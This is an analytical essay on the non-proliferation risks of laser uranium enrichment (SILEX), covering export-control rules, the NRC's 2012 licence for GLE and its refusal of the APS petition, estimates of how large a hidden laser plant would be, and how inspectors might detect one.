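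Even the black box sale would leave some risk. A government could seize the plant, expel the inspectors and abandon its promises. It would then have to run a complicated machine without the people who understood it, much as Iran's laser laboratory in Tehran did after its foreign scientists left. A country with a strong laser industry, like South Korea, might manage much better.

### How officials would classify a laser

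A government is more likely to receive an application to export one laser than an entire plant. The controls on that laser depend on what the maker designed it for, how well it performs and what the buyer wants to do with it.

| Laser | Question for the licensing officer | Rule | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for a uranium enrichment project | Did someone especially design or prepare it to separate uranium isotopes? | Trigger List | Safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities, formal government assurances and the special rules on enrichment |
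| Advanced research or industrial laser | Does it match one of the technical descriptions on the list? | Dual-Use List | An export licence, with a statement and assurance about its use |
| Ordinary commercial laser | Is there reason to think it is for nuclear explosives? | Catch-all | A licence requirement only if the answer is yes |

The Trigger List gives examples of equipment that meets the "especially designed or prepared" test, so a new kind of enrichment laser can fall under it without an amendment. The Dual-Use List, by contrast, covers only items that match its technical descriptions. A laser that falls just outside them is not on the list, even if an enrichment laboratory could use it.

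An ordinary customer can still buy a listed laser. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), officials should consider whether the laser suits the buyer's stated use, whether that use makes sense for the buyer, whether the laser is for an enrichment plant, and whether the buyer has used secret or illegal purchasing methods before. For example, they should question a hospital's order for a laser with no medical use. They should refuse a sale to a country without nuclear weapons if the laser is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside safeguards.

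The catch-all rule is narrower because it mentions only nuclear explosive activity. If a secret enrichment laboratory ordered an unlisted laser, a government could argue that the laboratory's work was connected with a bomb, but it might have evidence only that the laboratory was enriching uranium without telling the IAEA. That evidence would be enough to refuse the sale if the laser were on the Dual-Use List.

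Governments may go further than the guidelines, and the United States does. The Department of Commerce applies the Dual-Use List through the Export Administration Regulations. Section 744.2 of those regulations requires a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods if the exporter knows they are for separating uranium isotopes, whether or not the work is under safeguards. Exports to some close partners are exempt.

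### Where the gaps are

The Trigger List has had a section on laser plants since the 1990s, and the 2011 rules on new enrichment methods fit SILEX closely. Recent commentary on SILEX sometimes claims that export control regimes do not yet address laser enrichment, which is wrong if it means that the rules leave it out. A fairer criticism is that the rules are better at controlling purpose-built enrichment equipment than at stopping a government from developing its own laser process.

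Such a government would need lasers, and many lasers are ordinary goods. A broader Dual-Use List would catch more of them, but licensing officers would then have to examine many harmless sales to factories and universities, and might become worse at spotting the few that mattered. The group tries to list only items that are both significant and controllable. This is sensible, but it means that some equipment useful for enrichment will always be off the list. For that equipment, the controls depend on intelligence about buyers and on companies that report suspicious orders.

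Knowledge is even harder to control. The rules on technology exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain, and no government can recall a published paper in any case. That leaves practical experience to protect, but people can gain some of it without working with uranium.

Working on other elements is one way to acquire expertise in laser enrichment. The Trigger List controls on centrifuges and diffusion also cover plants that separate the isotopes of most other elements, but governments decide case by case for laser methods because the connection with uranium depends on the element. This is reasonable, as lasers can produce isotopes for medicine and electronics, and some of those processes have little in common with uranium enrichment. But South Korea's secret uranium experiments apparently grew out of a laser project on gadolinium, and SILEX began with work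 on elements such as chlorine and silicon. A licensing officer could therefore be wrong to treat a laser isotope project as harmless because it involves another element, and governments may judge the same project differently.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group changes its guidelines only by consensus, which makes gaps in them hard to fix quickly. Any one of its 48 members, which include Russia, China, the United States and US allies, can block a change. The Trigger List was more than fourteen years old before it had a laser entry. The consensus rule also protects the existing controls, because a majority that wanted to export more could not weaken them. Slow amendment does less harm where a rule, such as the "especially designed or prepared" test, is general enough to cover new equipment without being changed.

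The guidelines let each government control additional items, so one that is worried about ordinary lasers can act without waiting for the others. Its controls will achieve less if other countries keep selling. If one member has refused an order for goods on the Dual-Use List, another member that receives the order should consult it before approving the sale. For refusals under the catch-all rule, the guidelines only encourage members to share information, so a laboratory that is refused an unlisted laser in one country has a better chance of buying it in another than it would if the laser were listed.

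## 2009 to 2013: the dispute over licensing the first SILEX plant

Export rules apply when equipment or knowledge leaves a country. GLE's first commercial plant would have been built in Wilmington, North Carolina, and only people with security clearances would have seen its classified parts. Critics thought the plant could still spread laser enrichment, because its success would lead other governments to develop the method themselves. They wanted the NRC to weigh that risk before it granted a licence.

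### The application and the first objections

Congress decided in 1990 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should license commercial enrichment plants under its rules for nuclear materials, with an environmental study and a formal hearing for each plant. GLE applied for a license on 26 June 2009, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*. At the time, GE owned 51% of GLE, Hitachi 25% and Cameco 24%.

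That September, eight arms control specialists objected in *Comment on General Electric-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) Laser Enrichment Facility EIS* (Acton, Albright, Cochran and five co-signatories, 2009). They warned of a "demonstration effect", arguing that if the United States seemed to accept laser enrichment as commercially viable, other states would want to develop it too, and inspectors would have great difficulty finding the plants. They asked the NRC to explicitly consider this risk in its decision. Thomas Cochran had served on the 1980 panel that found the advanced methods no more dangerous than centrifuges, though the panel had added that this might change.

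James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had set out the reasoning in the journal *Survival*. He treated proliferation as an external cost of nuclear power, like pollution. The people who build and use a plant do not bear that cost, so market prices do not reflect it, and governments have to take it into account when they fund or license a technology. He thought regulators should be willing to refuse some licences for this reason.

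### Slakey and Cohen's case for stopping SILEX

In *Nature* in March 2010, Francis Slakey, a Georgetown University physicist who also worked for the American Physical Society, and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, urged Congress to discourage the technology. They also wanted the NRC to examine proliferation risks when it licensed plants, a barrier they believed "would discourage commercial research and development in this area". Both supported nuclear power. UC Irvine's *Laser nuclear technology might pose security risk* (2010) quotes an NPR interview in which Slakey said that managing the risks carefully was in the industry's interest.

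Their argument depended on comparing risks with benefits, which Slakey and Cohen explained in a longer article that July. They estimated that enrichment for American reactors cost about $1.8 billion a year. If lasers halved that cost and consumers received all the savings, the average household would pay 66 cents a month less for electricity. Under generous assumptions about the growth of nuclear power and the price of uranium, the saving rose to $1.85. But the developer expected to win at most a quarter of the market within 15 years, which reduced the saving to about 45 cents.

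Even a saving of forty-five cents a month for each of the 113.6 million American households comes to more than 600 million dollars a year. The calculation leaves out any benefit from relying less on foreign suppliers. Slakey and Cohen also quantify the benefit but not the risk, so their comparison cannot show that the risk is greater.

They were more persuasive about the alternatives to laser enrichment. Their 66-cent estimate of the saving was based on average enrichment costs at the time, which included old diffusion plants at 160 dollars per SWU. Modern centrifuge plants cost about 80 dollars per SWU, so the country could get much of that saving by switching to centrifuges, without a new technology.

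### What the petition asked for

On 10 November 2010 Slakey petitioned the NRC on behalf of the APS, which represents research physicists in universities, government laboratories and industry. The society wanted one new paragraph in the licensing rules. It would require anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant to assess the proliferation risks of building and operating it. (Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.)

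The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society* (2010) lists three questions that the society thought an assessment had to answer:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without detection?
- Does the technology need unusual components whose purchase would reveal that someone was building a plant?

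The NRC already considered some of these matters in different parts of a licence review. The society called this a "net effect" approach and feared that the NRC could overlook a dangerous property of a new technology because nobody had to assess the matters together.

The society based its legal argument on the Atomic Energy Act, which bars the NRC from licensing a plant that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". GE Hitachi, the GE business that controlled GLE, pointed to a 2005 case in which the NRC had declined to consider proliferation when licensing another enrichment plant. Slakey and Cohen replied that the NRC had based that decision on environmental law alone, so it did not settle what the Atomic Energy Act allowed. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had said in May 2010 that evaluating a plant for proliferation risk was "well within our authority".

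The NRC received comments from 2,389 people and organisations, mostly in identical emails. Only two, an industry representative and a private individual, opposed the petition. The 50 individual letters in favour are better evidence of support than the emails. Kimball and Ingram wrote one of these letters (*POGO joins groups in supporting a petition to require proliferation assessments*) with other specialists, including the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel and a former NRC commissioner, Peter Bradford. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing Package for Meeting with the American Physical Society* (2012) records that Howard Berman and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also wrote in support.

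Kimball, Ingram and their co-signatories argued to the NRC that other countries would imitate SILEX, and they quoted the US government making the same argument years earlier. In 1999 the government, with the NRC's participation, had assessed the proliferation risks of its SILEX agreement with Australia. It had concluded that "success with SILEX would renew interest in laser enrichment", both from countries with peaceful aims and from those seeking an easier route to a bomb.

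### The company's unpublished review

GE Hitachi had already commissioned an outside review of the risks in 2010. Acton said it was seven pages long, three of which were biographies of the reviewers, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). The company did not publish the review, saying it contained proprietary information.

The reviewers concluded that a commercial SILEX plant would pose no greater proliferation risk than a centrifuge plant. Grossman (2012) saw the document and reported in *Closely Held Report Discounts Proliferation Risk of Lasers for Making Nuclear Fuel* that they considered the technology "beyond the technical and possibly financial capability of most proliferation states". According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, another specialist who read the company's assessment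 quoted it as saying that the greatest barrier to the technology's spread was its technical difficulty compared with centrifuges. In Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy*, Donald Kerr, a reviewer and former director of Los Alamos, disputed the claim that a laser plant would be smaller and harder to find.

Iraq and Iran both struggled with lasers, which supports the reviewers' view of the technical difficulty. But centrifuges are a poor standard of safety, since Pakistan based its bomb programme on them and Iran and North Korea both built centrifuge plants in secret. The phrase "most proliferation states" also allows for exceptions, and a country with South Korea's skills might be one. An analysis of about four pages probably could not have examined such cases closely.

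The APS cited the review as evidence that a company could assess proliferation risks without revealing secrets, delaying its project or spending much money. But the review was short, and it does not show that a company could avoid those problems while producing an assessment detailed enough to be useful.

### The licence of 25 September 2012

The NRC staff issued the environmental study and the safety report for the plant in February 2012. On 14 September, Energy Daily's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks Of Laser Enrichment Require Fuller NRC Review* (2012) reported that 19 specialists had made a last appeal for a formal proliferation assessment. The NRC's licensing board authorised the licence five days later, and the staff issued it on 25 September. It was the first licence for a commercial laser enrichment plant. The company said controls at the plant would prevent enrichment above 8%.

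A week later, Macfarlane (2012), who had succeeded Jaczko as NRC chairman, told the head of Physicians for Social Responsibility that the staff were still reviewing the petition.

GLE had applied under the existing rules, and it would have been unfair to make the company wait indefinitely for a rule the NRC might never adopt. But the NRC had held the petition for almost two years. By licensing the plant before ruling on the petition, it ensured that its decision could no longer affect the project that had prompted the petition.

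### Why the NRC refused the petition

The staff recommended refusal in October 2012, and the commissioners agreed on 22 May 2013. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives two main reasons.

The NRC argued that companies should not write such assessments because they have no access to intelligence about which governments want enrichment technology or how they might get it. The State Department, the Department of Energy and other parts of the executive branch have this information and are responsible for non-proliferation policy. The NRC consults them regularly and did not think a licence hearing was the place to make foreign policy.

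The NRC also argued that its existing rules served non-proliferation. A licensed plant must have guards, account for its nuclear material, protect its computers and restrict secret information to people with clearances and a need to know. Inspectors check that it does not enrich uranium beyond its permitted level, and exports need separate licences. The NRC called these rules "a tapestry of protection" and said the APS had not identified a gap in them.

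The first argument is strong for questions about foreign governments, since GLE could not have known what Iran was planning. But two of the APS's three questions were mainly about the design of the technology, which GLE knew best. The APS had also suggested that the NRC could ask other agencies to help review each assessment, so GLE's lack of intelligence about foreign governments would not have been decisive. A better objection is that honest answers would have been largely secret, because a list of components that would reveal a hidden plant would also show somebody what to buy to build one.

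The existing rules protect material and secrets at the plant, but they do not stop a foreign team from developing its own process after hearing that SILEX works. The NRC answered that its role was not to encourage or discourage any technology. The possibility that a licence might show a technology to be feasible or commercially viable was "not a consideration in the NRC licensing process". The NRC acknowledged that a technology it refused to license might be developed abroad, but said it did not consider this either. It therefore set aside both the critics' main reason for refusing a licence and one of the main reasons for granting one.

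Another NRC reply raises doubts about how closely the agency had looked at the subject. One commenter asked whether someone could adapt laser technology to purify plutonium, and mentioned the plant that the Department of Energy had once planned for this purpose. The NRC called the idea speculative and said it was not aware of any supporting information. However, Livermore had run plutonium through plant-scale laser equipment in 1984. The NRC may have meant only that nobody had shown this for SILEX, but its answer referred to laser technology in general.

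### The instruction to review the rules

Along with their decision, the commissioners instructed the staff to "periodically review our regulations and guidance" to make sure they could meet new proliferation challenges from enrichment or reprocessing plants that use "technologies the NRC has not previously licensed" (Bavol 2013, *Staff Requirements*).

The instruction came mainly from comments by Macfarlane and fellow commissioner William Magwood, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*. Macfarlane wanted a more comprehensive strategy for assessing the risks of technologies that companies asked the NRC to license, though she did not think the system was "broken or deficient".

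This was a weak concession, because the commissioners set no interval for the reviews and did not require the staff to publish them. The instruction's literal wording also left out SILEX, which the NRC had licensed eight months earlier.

The commissioners also told the staff to document points that future applicants could consider while designing a plant, and suggested that the three questions in the American Physical Society's petition might be good ones for companies to think about. The society had wanted the answers to be compulsory. After the NRC rejected the petition, the society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013) urged companies to commission independent assessments voluntarily.

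### Does a successful plant invite imitation?

A licence alone is weak evidence that a process works, because the NRC does not judge whether a plant will make money. GLE never built the Wilmington plant, so we don't know what other governments would have done if the plant had succeeded.

Much of the cost of developing a new enrichment method comes from not knowing whether it can work outside a laboratory. A plant that sold fuel year after year would have shown that laser enrichment can, even if the owner revealed nothing about the equipment. Officials asking for money to develop lasers could then have pointed to a working example, which nobody in Iraq or Iran had been able to do.

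Slakey and Cohen claimed that enrichment technology does not usually spread to hostile states until somebody has proved it industrially. The record of secret programmes supports only a weaker claim, because governments do try unproven and uneconomic methods. Iran and Iraq both tried lasers without a commercial plant to copy, and Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which no fuel supplier was using. Industrial proof might still have persuaded both countries to spend more on lasers.

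An enrichment process could also be dangerous without succeeding commercially, since a weapons programme could afford a process that the fuel market would reject. Some supporters of the petition made this point to the NRC, and one added that GLE's test loop and its plans for a larger plant would already show that the technology worked. If so, refusing the licence would have come too late to hide the most important information.

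Countries with large nuclear industries would probably have been the first to imitate GLE. Specialists expected Brazil, France and Russia to increase their research if GLE succeeded, according to a 2010 news article that the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011) enclosed with its letters to the State Department. None of these countries needed lasers to enrich uranium. The danger would have come later, as more companies made specialised equipment and more engineers learned to use it. Centrifuge technology reached Pakistan in roughly this way, through a man who worked for a contractor.

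The argument that success encourages imitation is plausible, but it does not show how many countries would imitate SILEX or how many would succeed. The NRC was right that political will, expertise, money and treaty obligations matter too.

### Would an American refusal have stopped others?

The critics' best precedent was the United States' decision in the 1970s to stop commercial reprocessing because it feared the spread of plutonium. Acton argued in *Survival* that this helped other countries to question whether they needed reprocessing, and counted only eight or nine that still did it in 2009. He acknowledged that American policy did not cause every cancellation. The NRC pointed out that a president, not the regulator, had made the American decision.

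Laser enrichment is a similar but ambiguous case. South Africa and France ended their programmes within a few years of USEC's decision to give up AVLIS. They may have taken the American failure as a warning, or just faced the same low enrichment prices. Neither example shows what happens when the United States gives up a technology that others think will be profitable.

An American official told the news service that refusing GLE a licence would return the rights to Australia, where Washington would no longer control them. GE Hitachi representatives agreed. They were probably exaggerating, because Silex Systems would still have had to look for a new partner under the 1999 agreement, which gave Washington a veto over transfers to third countries.

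Refusing a licence could have delayed SILEX considerably, but it could not have stopped a foreign team from developing a different laser process. Slakey and Cohen accepted that somebody might eventually commercialise the technology, but argued that delay was still worthwhile, partly because it would allow time for better safeguards. Their case for delay is reasonable, but it is much more modest than the headline call to stop the technology.

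### Who was left to assess the risk?

In 2010 an NRC spokesman said that Congress or an agency such as the State Department would be better placed to judge whether other nations would follow the American example. The NRC had not asked Congress or any such agency to make that judgment. The State Department refused to release its 1999 assessment and would not say whether it planned another.

The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, a disarmament group, asked the department for a new assessment in August 2010 and again a year later. It understood that officials in 1999 had seen significant risks if the technology spread widely, but had thought SILEX unlikely to succeed commercially. The group had not seen the whole 1999 document, so this account may be incomplete. If it is right, the government's reassurance depended on SILEX being unlikely to succeed commercially, and GLE was now trying to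 make it succeed.

The NRC nevertheless cited the 1999 assessment as proof that the executive branch had already considered the risks of SILEX. The staff's draft had expressed confidence that the responsible agencies performed "all necessary proliferation assessments" well before a company applied for a licence. The commissioners changed this to a more general statement that the agencies assess and address proliferation risks.

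Even the 1999 assessment was done only because SILEX came from abroad and the United States needed an agreement with Australia. An American who invented an enrichment method would have to report it to the Department of Energy, which would decide what to classify. The law does not require an assessment of whether the invention would encourage other countries. The NRC was confident that secrecy would be enough.

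The government could have examined the proliferation risk of SILEX more openly. In 1995 the Department of Energy studied whether the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser laboratory at Livermore with links to weapons research, would harm non-proliferation. It held a public hearing and invited comments on a draft. Officials could have studied SILEX in a similar way, keeping the technical details in a secret annex while telling the public how they weighed the risk of imitation.

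No agency seems to have published an assessment of the security risks from new laser methods. MIT's *Principal Investigator R Kemp*, a profile of the nuclear security researcher R. Scott Kemp, describes the field as having no systematic assessment of these risks. The executive branch was responsible for managing them, but the 2013 decision left nobody with a duty to assess them publicly before the next laser plant was considered for a licence.

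## Whether a laser plant could be hidden

In its petition, the American Physical Society asked, among other things, whether someone could build and run a laser plant undetected. The NRC refused the petition in 2013, leaving that question without a public answer. Ryan Snyder, the physicist who had modelled condensation repression, tried to answer it from the open literature, and analysts were still relying on his estimate in 2026.

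### Snyder's estimate

Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, called condensation repression the third generation of laser enrichment, after the atomic and molecular methods. He used the enrichment he expected at each stage to work out how an operator could link stages to get from natural uranium to weapons grade. He then asked how good the lasers would have to be, and how much space, electricity and skill the plant would need.

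Because details of SILEX are secret, he had to assume a good deal. He wrote only that SILEX "may be one example" of the process. He calculated the enrichment per stage himself, since the developers have published no measurements he could use, and he had to discuss several possible lasers because he did not know which kind they had chosen.

His model plant would make 32.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. It would occupy about 300 square metres, less than a basketball court. He estimated that it would use less than a fifth as much electricity per SWU as Urenco's centrifuges. The International Panel on Fissile Materials said only that the space, energy and skills required "may be less" than for a comparable centrifuge plant.

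The floor area covers only the enrichment cascade. A weapons programme would also need space to make or store UF6 and to turn the product into metal. Snyder also assumed an ideal cascade, which never mixes streams of different enrichment and so wastes no separative work. Real plants waste some, so they would need more space. The estimate could also be too high, because a process that enriched more at each stage than he assumed would need less space.

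Other physicists can check Snyder's reasoning, most of which is in a technical supplement to the article, but they cannot compare it with SILEX itself because the details are classified. The Panel concluded that people with access to the real design should conduct a formal public assessment.

Nobody has published a second estimate of how large a hidden laser plant would be. NTI repeated the basketball-court figure in 2026 without a new calculation. CSIS relied on public information and the developer's claims. A group at MIT said it had done its own assessment of SILEX for policymakers, but the profile of the project gives no findings. GE Hitachi never published its reviewers' report. The public debate about the plant's size therefore depends largely on one model of a process that may or may not be SILEX.

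### What Snyder thought five years later

In May 2021 Snyder presented *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium* to the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Snyder (2021) called his earlier paper "fairly limited" and said he would now have concentrated on the broader physics, because a growing number of technologies could use it.

He warned against judging the danger by whether GLE succeeded. A weapons programme might succeed with a related process even if GLE failed. Success at GLE would increase research interest around the world, and people, knowledge and equipment would move through more channels that governments find hard to monitor.

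Some of that movement had started without GLE. Researchers in several countries were developing suitable lasers for other purposes, such as detecting chemicals. Others were studying condensation repression with substitutes for uranium, and one line of work aimed to produce an isotope of boron for treating cancer. Snyder saw this as a new route to nuclear latency, in which a country acquires most of the skills for a weapons programme without deciding to have one.

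He also thought that the lasers might not be the hardest part, and that any difficulty probably lay in collecting the enriched gas and processing it between stages on the way to high enrichment. This is somewhat reassuring, because an institute can become very good at lasers without learning how to handle uranium gas. The spread of laser expertise, which worries most commentators, is therefore an incomplete measure of how close anyone is to a working plant.

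Snyder wanted better safeguards and export controls, but his presentation weakens the case for focusing on GLE. If the relevant science is spreading through medicine and chemistry, stopping one company would remove only some of the risk.

### The plant that would fit in a cafeteria

NTI compares Snyder's small plant with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres, and concludes that satellite imagery would be less effective at detecting laser plants. The comparison exaggerates how much less space lasers need, because the plants have very different capacities. Snyder gave his model a capacity of 9,000 SWU a year, and Urenco's plant at Almelo has more than 500 times as much.

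Snyder's plant produces about 30 SWU per square metre a year. Almelo's output per square metre would be that low only if the plant covered 170,000 square metres. Modern commercial centrifuges may therefore produce at least as much per square metre as his lasers would, and Snyder seems to have suspected this. In 2021 he said that a laser plant needed less space than "most centrifuge designs", and put Urenco's name after the phrase with a question mark.

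A country building its first centrifuges would not have machines as good as Urenco's, so a small, basic plant makes a better comparison. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an article in which MIT's R. Scott Kemp described such a plant. Kemp wrote that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

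A building the size of a cafeteria and one the size of a basketball court are about equally hard to pick out in satellite images. Real plants with roughly this capacity also exist. Snyder's list of centrifuge countries gives North Korea about 8,000 SWU a year and Iran about 5,000, both with question marks. Any evidence that lasers make a plant easier to hide has to come from something other than the size of the building.

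NTI and CSIS also worry that lasers would shorten the time a state needs to make weapons uranium, because the process might need fewer stages. Fewer stages could make a plant quicker to start or rearrange. But a running plant with a capacity of 9,000 SWU a year makes about the same amount of weapons uranium whether it uses lasers or centrifuges. A laser programme would be much faster only if the state could add capacity more quickly, and nobody has shown that it could.

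### What the clues can show

Satellite imagery is good at finding large or unusual construction. In 2003 the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* contrasted North Korea's reactors and reprocessing plant, which were large and already known to inspectors, with its enrichment programme, which posed different verification problems. Images can also show that a known site has grown or acquired new fences. They cannot show what is happening under an ordinary roof, as the argument over Lashkar Ab'ad in 2013 demonstrated. The same limit applies to a small centrifuge plant, but a larger one, with long cascade halls, may be easier to recognise than a laser plant of the same capacity.

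**Electricity** use is a weak clue to a hidden laser or centrifuge plant. Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told the APS that the two older techniques, diffusion and centrifuges, tend to be energy intensive "and are therefore easily detectable", unlike lasers. This is true of diffusion but not of centrifuges. At Urenco's level of efficiency, a centrifuge plant with the capacity of Snyder's model would use about 450,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 40 American homes. Snyder's lasers would use less than 90,000, about as much as nine homes. Less efficient centrifuges would use more, but Kemp's diesel generator could still run the plant. The laser plant may well use less power, but neither would stand out on a national grid.

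**The uranium supply** gives inspectors a better chance of detecting a hidden plant. Making 30 kg of 90% enriched uranium takes nearly six tonnes of natural uranium at 0.25% tails, whichever machine does the enriching. The state has to mine or buy that uranium, purify it and convert it to UF6. Each step requires staff and produces records and waste, often at sites that inspectors already visit. A secret conversion plant would give inspectors a second facility to look for.

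CSIS overstates this point when it says that any enrichment technology must rely on UF6, because the atomic laser method uses uranium metal. Metal also comes from a chemical plant, but inspectors who looked only for UF6 would miss it. Tracking the uranium supply is also a poor way to detect laboratory work. South Korea's undeclared stock of uranium metal went unnoticed for about two decades. Diverting tonnes of uranium every year would be much harder to overlook.

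Environmental samples can provide the most direct proof of a hidden plant. In *The Emerging Safeguards Challenge of Laser Isotope Separation Technologies* (2005), Whichello, Chitumbo and two other IAEA specialists expected an undeclared laser plant to be difficult to detect but also "messy", leaving abundant traces of feed, product and tails. They were writing about laser methods in general, and it is not publicly known how clean a SILEX plant would be.

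Enriched particles at a site that has declared no enrichment are hard for a government to explain, and they may also show how the uranium was enriched. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234, which is lighter than uranium-235. A centrifuge separates isotopes by mass, so it concentrates both. A laser tuned to uranium-235 does not necessarily affect uranium-234 in the same way. In *Forensic Signatures from Laser Isotope Separation*, a Georgia Tech thesis, Burns (2022) used a mathematical model to compare the isotope ratios the two methods would produce. He applied it to hypothetical samples, so the technique still needs to be tested on real laser-enriched uranium, which is scarce.

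Inspectors have to know where to take samples and be able to get there, and a clean result does not rule out enrichment elsewhere. *Isotope Enrichment Detection by Laser Ablation* (2010), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, rated sample analysis as much more effective than the enrichment monitors then in use, but noted the delay from shipping samples to a laboratory and analyzing them.

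**Purchases** look like the most worrying aspect of laser enrichment. CSIS says centrifuges need special steels and carbon-fibre parts that governments control tightly, while laser enrichment uses lasers and optics that factories and hospitals buy every day. The IAEA specialists had said in 2005 that laser and vacuum systems for enrichment would be "virtually indistinguishable" from ordinary industrial ones. A supplier who sees only one order may have no reason to be suspicious.

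There are two reasons to doubt that the contrast is so sharp. First, Kemp argues that a basic centrifuge does not require controlled materials. If so, purchases are weaker evidence of a centrifuge program than CSIS supposes. Second, some laser equipment is not ordinary. One person interviewed by The National Interest in 2013 said that much of the equipment for SILEX might be custom-made, so an order for a part with no other use would arouse suspicion. This would be most useful for detecting a state trying to copy SILEX, since a state developing its own process might order different equipment.

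**The movement of specialists** can reveal a programme before it has any uranium. An analyst might take an interest in laser physicists who take jobs at a nuclear institute, stop publishing or begin working with uranium chemists. But many laser physicists have nothing to do with uranium, so most such moves will be innocent. A group of engineers who design very fast rotors is easier to single out, because fewer industries need them. Even so, A. Q. Khan's departure for Pakistan shows that knowing a centrifuge specialist has moved does not always stop a programme.

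None of these clues is likely to be enough alone to reveal a plant. The IAEA combines them in a "state evaluation", which compares what a government has declared with trade data, open publications, images and inspection results. A laser order that looks harmless to its supplier may look suspicious if uranium is also missing and a research group has stopped publishing. On this evidence, a laser plant would probably be somewhat harder to find than a centrifuge plant of equal capacity, mainly because its equipment and staff have so many other uses. The difference is much smaller than the comparison with commercial plants suggests.

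### Kemp's argument that the barrier has already fallen

Small centrifuge plants are so hard to find that some specialists doubt whether lasers would change much. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. He also found that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely difficult to detect.

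Kemp had advised the State Department on non-proliferation, and his research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Machine tools and engineering knowledge that were advanced in the 1950s had become ordinary. By 2014, he said, "there is really no way to stop countries from producing centrifuges" suitable for weapons.

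In his view, an inability to run a research programme still held some states back. He gave Libya as an example and Iraq as a possible one. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges never built a bomb, either because they faced no serious threat or because they valued their ties with other countries more. So he wanted governments to do more to address the reasons states seek weapons, by reducing threats to their security and making the pursuit of a bomb shameful instead of prestigious.

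If Kemp is right, a ban on laser enrichment would achieve little against a competent and determined government, which could build centrifuges instead. The same reasoning makes lasers less attractive to such a government, because they are unproven and twenty countries have already developed centrifuges. *Nuclear Proliferation Using Laser Isotope Separation*, a Livermore conference paper from 2001, likewise predicted that most suspicions would involve established technologies, because states seeking weapons would probably use tested methods.

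His argument does not apply to lasers. Twenty countries have shown that centrifuges can be built with modest means, but the secret laser programmes produced only milligrams, and supply problems hampered those in Iraq and Iran. Export controls could be effective against a complicated laser system even if they are nearly useless against a simple centrifuge.

The record suggests that controls can be of some use even against centrifuges. Iran took risks to obtain drawings and parts from abroad, so foreign help was probably of some value to it. Kemp himself accepted that technical obstacles can make a badly organised programme's problems worse. Delays are useful because they give inspectors more time and allow governments to change their minds. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, praised the article but doubted that it would settle the matter. In *Rethinking the Prevention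 of Nuclear Proliferation*, he wrote that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict the supply of technology or to influence the demand for weapons.

The best reason to keep controls on lasers, then, is that the controls might preserve a barrier that has mostly disappeared for centrifuges. That barrier would weaken if laser enrichment became an ordinary industry with many suppliers. Kemp's colleagues at MIT thought that laser enrichment could reduce some proliferation dangers and increase others, depending on the circumstances, so whether it would raise or lower the overall danger is debatable.

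### How much protection the engineering gives

For now, the difficulty of the engineering probably does more to prevent proliferation than any rule. By 2003 USEC had given up on both AVLIS and SILEX. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that when General Electric bought the SILEX rights three years later, few people even in the nuclear industry took much notice, because lasers seemed to be one more enrichment method that would never be profitable.

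Specialists disagree about which part of laser enrichment is hard. The IAEA group said in 2005 that a decade of progress had made suitable lasers widely available. NTI wrote in 2026 that obtaining high-powered lasers would probably remain a significant barrier for many states. They may have had different processes in mind, since a laser that can separate isotopes in a laboratory can't necessarily run a plant. Snyder would expect the difficulty to be in the gas handling.

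CSIS considers the barriers prohibitive for terrorists and is more concerned about technologically capable states, naming Iran. This seems right. The countries most able to build a secret laser plant have serious laser industries and nuclear institutes, so inspectors can search those countries more carefully than others.

The difficulty of laser enrichment also makes a secret programme easier to detect. A programme that takes fifteen years, hires hundreds of people and keeps replacing failed equipment gives outsiders far more to notice than one that works quickly. But this only helps if somebody is looking. Iraq's laser programme failed, yet it stayed secret for about thirteen years.

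### What inspectors would need

In a report that The National Interest quoted in 2013, the IAEA described its experience with laser enrichment as "very limited", because no declared plant of this kind was operating under safeguards. The agency also warned that its guidelines on the technology were becoming obsolete and that too few of its staff understood it.

Inspectors have had some training. ISPO's *July 2006 Liaisons* (2006), a newsletter about American support for the IAEA, describes a week that twelve inspectors spent in June 2006 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which stood in for a fictitious country called Freedonia. American staff played Freedonia's officials, and one inspector with 16 years at the agency said they were the toughest he had ever met. The inspectors visited a magnet factory, a waste plant and a laser laboratory, where they had to consider whether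 a state could use "absolutely common and legitimate lasers" for enrichment.

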